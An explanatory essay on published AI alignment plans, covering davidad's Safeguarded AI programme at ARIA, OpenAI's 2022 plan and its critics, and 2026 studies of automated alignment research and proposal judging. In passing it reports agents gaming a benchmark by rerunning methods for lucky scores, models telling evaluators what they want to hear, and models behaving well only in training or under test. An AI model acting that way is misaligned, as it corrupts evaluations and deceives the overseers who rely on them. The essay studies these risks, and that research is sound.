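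Davidad answered that his plan would make coordination easier. He argued that if governments and companies believed even the winner of a race might face catastrophe, they would be more willing to join a project that gave each of them a say in the result. Kolly and Segerie pointed out that nobody had decided who the parties would be or how much weight each would get.

A reader of the list found a problem with the bargaining. Davidad would consider only outcomes that leave everyone at least as well off as they would be without superintelligence. But some people might feel worse off whenever life improves for those they regard as heretics. If two such fanatics defined heresy differently, at least one of them could object to any improvement in anyone's life, and then no outcome would qualify. The bargaining rule would have to discount some preferences, and davidad had not said which.

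### From plan to programme

In 2023 davidad became a programme director at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, so he could fund the work himself. He published a programme thesis in early 2024, when *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture* reported that he would have between £10 million and £50 million to grant over three years. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, now gives a budget of £59 million. The programme had three parts: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning to produce AI systems that could use those tools, and applications in areas such as energy grids. Davidad hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade people to deploy powerful AI only with this kind of guarantee.

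In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part just before applications closed. Davidad wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He expected ordinary commercial development to soon provide most of the abilities he had planned to fund, and thought it more likely than not that he would select none of the applicants. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work into the tools. It later dropped a planned second round of applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, saying that AI progress had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

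Davidad handed the programme to Nora Ammann, who had helped run it from the beginning, and became a technical adviser. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (April 2026) explains that directors typically serve for three years. Davidad had served for almost three, so his departure is not in itself a sign that the plan had failed.

Ammann's thesis *Safeguarded AI*, published in May 2026, has a different aim. Ammann wants open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write software and prove it correct, so that society can better withstand attacks and accidents. The thesis keeps much of davidad's technical design, including the common language for models of different kinds and limits on how far the probability of harm may rise above what it would be if nobody had acted. It drops the expectation that countries will agree in time to use powerful AI only in this way. Ammann also lists open questions,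 such as whether the most advanced models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030, and asks for feedback.

The programme runs until the end of 2027, when davidad expects it to have some useful tools. In 2022 he estimated that OAA would take five to ten years, which some people thought absurdly short. He now says OAA would already need to be ready to prevent the deployment of extremely dangerous superintelligence.

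### Davidad's change of view

By January 2026 davidad had also become much more hopeful about AI itself. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, Vals and davidad discuss his belief that AI development is "in the right basin", meaning that today's models are flawed but will probably converge on good values if they keep reflecting and improving themselves. His main reason is that they learn from all of human literature before anyone trains them to pursue goals. He put the remaining risk at 5–8%, which he still considered unacceptable, and later told The Cognitive Revolution that it was below 5%. He expects some AIs to go rogue, but thinks many good ones will form a coalition against them and use the programme's tools to prove things to one another.

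This view is harder to examine than the plan it replaced, because davidad relies heavily on his own conversations with models. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he can't transfer this evidence to anyone else. Vals objected that many people still reported lies from Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models davidad most admired. A reader of the dialogue called the underlying theory "only a promissory note" and listed the missing details.

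Ammann says the programme changed direction because AI advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement became less likely. Kolly and Segerie had warned of both in 2023, writing that the plan could fail rapidly if highly capable AI arrived early or the companies could not agree. Davidad had addressed these conditions only briefly. The 2022 post mentions the need for a willing coalition at the end of the hypothesis about proofs. The whole plan depended on the answer to problem 11, which the list gives in a single sentence about limiting and monitoring computing power.

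Neither ARIA nor davidad cites the technical objections as a reason for the change. Davidad still thinks that proofs and containment could work for narrow tasks if the world were willing to wait, but nobody has tested this at anything like the scale he proposed. Events have therefore supported the critics on timing and politics, but we still don't know whether anyone could have built the world-model or defined the penalty that was supposed to rule out manipulation.

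## What are the objections to publishing whole plans, and how well can readers judge them?

In OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu proposed building an AI system just capable and trustworthy enough to help people solve the rest of the alignment problem. The plan needed neither a formal model of the world nor an international agreement. Critics then answered a public challenge to find its flaws, so it is a good case for studying what readers can contribute.

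### The plan and its stated limits

The plan has three parts. The first, which OpenAI was already using, is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. People preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to a model 100 times larger without this training. But OpenAI warned that as tasks become harder for people to judge, models might learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear.

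OpenAI would therefore also train models to help with the judging. In one experiment, people found 50% more flaws in a model's summaries when a model supplied critical comments. Finally, once models were capable enough, they would do most of the alignment research and people would mainly review it. This depends on OpenAI's openly stated assumption that evaluating alignment research is much easier than producing it.

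OpenAI listed five limitations:

- It had invested too little in robustness (making systems behave well in unusual conditions) and interpretability (working out what happens inside them).
- AI assistants might amplify their own subtle flaws when they helped to evaluate other models.
- Lessons from current models might not carry over if AI changed abruptly.
- The hardest parts of alignment might have little to do with the training signal.
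- The least capable model that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use unless somebody had aligned it properly.

The last of these could make the whole plan fail, because OpenAI would have to solve the problem before getting any help with it.

### What the critics found

One respondent to Rob Bensinger's December 2022 challenge spent about two hours on OpenAI's plan and called it "just a meta-plan". In the respondent's paraphrase, OpenAI did not know how to solve alignment, so it would build an AI to make people smarter and then try again.

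The respondent also compared the plan to a proof. If a theorem assumes X, but no step of the proof would fail if X were false, something is wrong with the proof. OpenAI said that robustness and interpretability research were important, yet none of the plan's three parts visibly depended on them. Either the plan didn't need this research or it left out the step that did. Readers can check any plan this way, even if they know little about the techniques. The respondent wanted OpenAI to publish predictions that would show when an assumption was false, and to set up a way to change the plan if that happened.

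Akash's *My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan* (2022) took about a week to write. Akash listed six things that would have to happen for the plan to prevent a catastrophe, and judged how well OpenAI had covered each.

| What has to happen | Akash's verdict |
|---|---|
| OpenAI builds an AI assistant that can help with alignment research | Adequate |
| OpenAI uses it mainly for alignment, and slows other research if necessary | Inadequate |
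| OpenAI can evaluate the strategies it proposes | Unclear |
| OpenAI can tell when it is safe to build a more powerful assistant | Unaddressed |
| Somebody uses aligned AI to end the period of acute risk | Unaddressed |
| People work out what future they want and use AI to reach it | Unaddressed |

Akash worried most about the second row. By Akash's count, OpenAI had about 100 researchers working mainly on making AI more capable and 30 working mainly on alignment. If an assistant tripled everybody's output, OpenAI would have the equivalent of 300 capability researchers and 90 alignment researchers. Dangerous systems would arrive sooner, and alignment research would not have gained on capability research. Akash also expected AI to help most with concrete problems where progress is easy to check, which describes capability research better than alignment research.

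Elverlin's *OpenAI's Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T.* (2023) tested the plan against a management checklist for whether goals are specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. Elverlin thought it failed on every count. Some of these demands seem unreasonable for a research plan. For example, Elverlin complained that nobody had defined "value aligned" precisely enough to put into computer code, but RLHF is appealing partly because it doesn't require such a definition.

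The complaint about timing was fairer. OpenAI had not said when it would move from one part of the plan to the next, or how it would divide its resources. In July 2023 it announced a "Superalignment" team and committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Leike, one of the team's two leaders, said in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that the team aimed to solve the alignment of superintelligence by mid-2027. The plan now had a deadline and a budget, though there is no evidence that OpenAI was responding to the criticism.

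Another respondent to the challenge argued that a sufficiently intelligent model will behave well in training, whether or not it is aligned, if it realises that this is the only way to be released. Good behaviour is then no evidence of alignment, so somebody who gave such a model a 5% chance of being aligned should still do so after it passed every test. OpenAI wanted its assistants to spot deceptive answers, but the five limitations it listed don't include a model behaving well only to get through training. This looks like an unmarked conceptual gap, although the respondent didn't say how capable a model would have to be for the argument to apply.

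### Leike's reply

Leike thanked the critics, asked for more criticism, and wrote a longer defence, which Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike Argues for Alignment Optimism* quotes. He gave five reasons for optimism. He thought AI was developing in a way that made alignment easier than it had once looked, and that the goal was modest. He also argued that evaluation is easier than generation in many fields, and that researchers could measure their progress and improve step by step. Finally, he was convinced that language models would become smart enough to do useful alignment research. He did not expect to persuade most of the forum's readers, but he wanted to give them more to criticise.

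In the discussion of *Why I'm optimistic about OpenAI's alignment approach*, a reader asked whether the plan would also require AI to do philosophy. Leike, one of the plan's authors, conceded that evaluation may not always be easier than generation in philosophy, since an AI could write a charismatic manifesto that was wrong but very hard to refute. He doubted that preventing the worst risks would require solving many new philosophical problems. The reader suggested training AI on every kind of reasoning in parallel, so that researchers would find out early if one kind was lagging. The exchange was productive because OpenAI had assumed, without stating any exceptions, that evaluation is easier than generation, and the reader's question led Leike to name a possible one.

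A second reader distinguished assisting research from doing it. Google Docs, for example, helps alignment researchers but isn't a plan for solving alignment. The reader doubted that a system could do good alignment research by itself without reasoning strategically about how to bring about results, and that reasoning could also make it dangerous. Leike thought the useful question was how much of this reasoning 95% or 99% of the work would need. He gave the example of an AI trained to prove theorems, which plans but has no goals beyond proving the current theorem. Akash agreed that such a system would be safe and useful, but said people would still have to find the right ideas and turn them into theorems.

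### The central step in 2026

One respondent to the 2022 challenge said that using language models for alignment research was "not going to work", because they were bad at mathematics and long chains of reasoning, but that criticism now looks wrong. Leike left OpenAI in 2024 and continued this work at Anthropic. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) reports that Claude now writes almost all of the research code there, and that an AI as good as people at alignment research is in sight.

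Leike also reported little progress on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, which have no clear test of whether an answer is good, though his team had focused on them for much of 2025. He counts automated alignment research among these tasks.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), avoided this difficulty by choosing failures that researchers can already measure. They studied ten, including flattering users, making up facts and saying something false under pressure. For each failure, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model, saw the scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

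(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.7 would therefore score 0.25. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if even one benchmark showed no improvement.

The best methods reduced all ten failures and also worked on a benchmark the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the human researchers could not see their results and revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

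Another experiment came closer to OpenAI's proposal. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early Opus model scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

These results are good evidence that AI can do useful alignment research. However, they don't test OpenAI's assumption that people can evaluate such research, because the research was evaluated with benchmarks. People had also already decided which failures mattered and how to measure them. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could also do well on all of these measures. Monitors caught the agents cheating on 39 of 1,601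 methods, mostly by rerunning the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

AI has helped most where progress is easy to check, roughly as Akash had predicted. Leike answers that researchers can make more of alignment measurable, and that where they can't, AI could try many ideas and filter the results afterwards. But filtering also depends on being able to recognise good research.

### Objections to publishing whole plans

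A plan published early may narrow how people think about the problem, because readers repair the steps they are given when they might otherwise have thought of a different route. As a precaution against a similar effect, participants in the 2022 challenge were asked for "unanchored thoughts" before MIRI had published its own. The respondent who spent two hours on the plan deleted one point at random to discourage anyone from treating the list as complete. Akash's method of listing what the plan needed to achieve is probably a better remedy. A reader who checked only the three parts that OpenAI described could easily have missed the three steps that it didn't address, but Akash's list made them obvious.

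A plan can also look complete when its hardest part is missing. OpenAI's plan gave its third part about as much space as RLHF, although RLHF was already in use and the third part was a hope that future AI would find what people had not. The usual defence is that even a wrong plan can teach people something, but this is true only if the plan is definite enough to test. OpenAI's plan has done fairly well by this standard, since researchers have now built and measured part of what it proposed, whereas davidad's plan still had no prototypes two years after Kolly and Segerie explained it. One respondent to the challenge took a middle position, arguing that AI assistants could reduce the number of problems people have to worry about, but that OpenAI was wrong to present the assistants as solutions.

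Plans can also reassure people more than they should. A company that relies on future AI to solve alignment is admitting that it doesn't know how to solve it. Some critics think such a company should say so prominently and, if it would prefer that everyone slow down, say that too. Otherwise, governments may assume that the problem is under control, which makes an agreement to slow down less likely.

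Elverlin went further, suggesting that OpenAI's plan might be "alignment-washing", by analogy with greenwashing. A commenter praised OpenAI for sharing the plan and replied that it might be vague only because it was an early version. Elverlin then stressed that the suspicion was very speculative and based substantially on a personal judgement about OpenAI's chief executive. OpenAI's list of limitations is also evidence against the suspicion, since a company that only wanted to look safe would have little reason to say that its plan might fail completely.

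Even so, OpenAI could have done more to prevent false reassurance. It said it could "likely" build systems aligned enough to substantially advance alignment research, but didn't estimate the chance that the whole plan would work. Armstrong gave his plan about a 10% chance of success and davidad gave his about 30%, so their readers are unlikely to think the problem is nearly solved.

A published plan also might not commit anyone to following it. The two-hour respondent asked who at OpenAI endorsed the plan, since an alignment team can't promise that the rest of the company will slow down. Elverlin doubted that OpenAI's chief executive would stop capability work if the alignment team found that its approach was failing. A better technical plan would not answer either concern, because neither is about whether the techniques work.

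### How reliable is the criticism?

All these replies depend on readers being able to tell a good plan from a bad one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether researchers and AI models agree about proposals for single research projects, which is an easier task than judging whole plans. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four experienced safety researchers scored each group of proposals independently, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

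Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% for scores given after discussion by researchers who said they were strongly confident. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher with the two people in the other pair, so the increase can't be due only to partners persuading each other. Some of the original disagreements arose because somebody had misread a proposal, while others were about whether a technique would work.

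For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimate that human researchers agree with the labels on these pairs 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

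Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, choosing correctly in 69% of them. If those pairs are among the same 92, it chose correctly in only about four of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it. These results are discouraging for using AI to sort through competing solutions to a problem.

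The human figures are not very encouraging either. The 77% applies only to cases where a researcher felt sure and saw a large difference. It also measures only agreement, since nobody carried out the projects to see which were worthwhile. Whole plans are probably harder to judge than single projects because they involve more steps and rest on guesses about AI systems that don't exist yet. Readers may judge better with more time, though. Akash spent a week on one plan, while a reader of the forum version of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. That reader thought neither the researchers nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion.

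Critics can also point to a particular flaw in a plan instead of scoring the whole plan, and other readers can check whether the flaw is there. A reader found a flaw in one criticism of OpenAI's plan in the same way. The two-hour respondent had argued that if there would be enough time to solve alignment while everyone used AI assistants, there would be enough time to solve it without them. The reader objected that the assistants might speed up alignment research by just enough to make the difference. The respondent agreed that the argument was wrong as written and replaced it with two questions: how much assistants would speed up each kind of research, and how well OpenAI could keep them from being used to make AI more capable.

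Several critics worried that AI assistants would speed up capability research, but their agreement is weaker evidence because they had been reading the same authors. The two-hour respondent, who had read most of what MIRI had published, claimed only three points as original and described three others as more or less copied from MIRI. Of the remaining seven, the respondent guessed that two or three would still have come to mind if MIRI had disappeared six years earlier.
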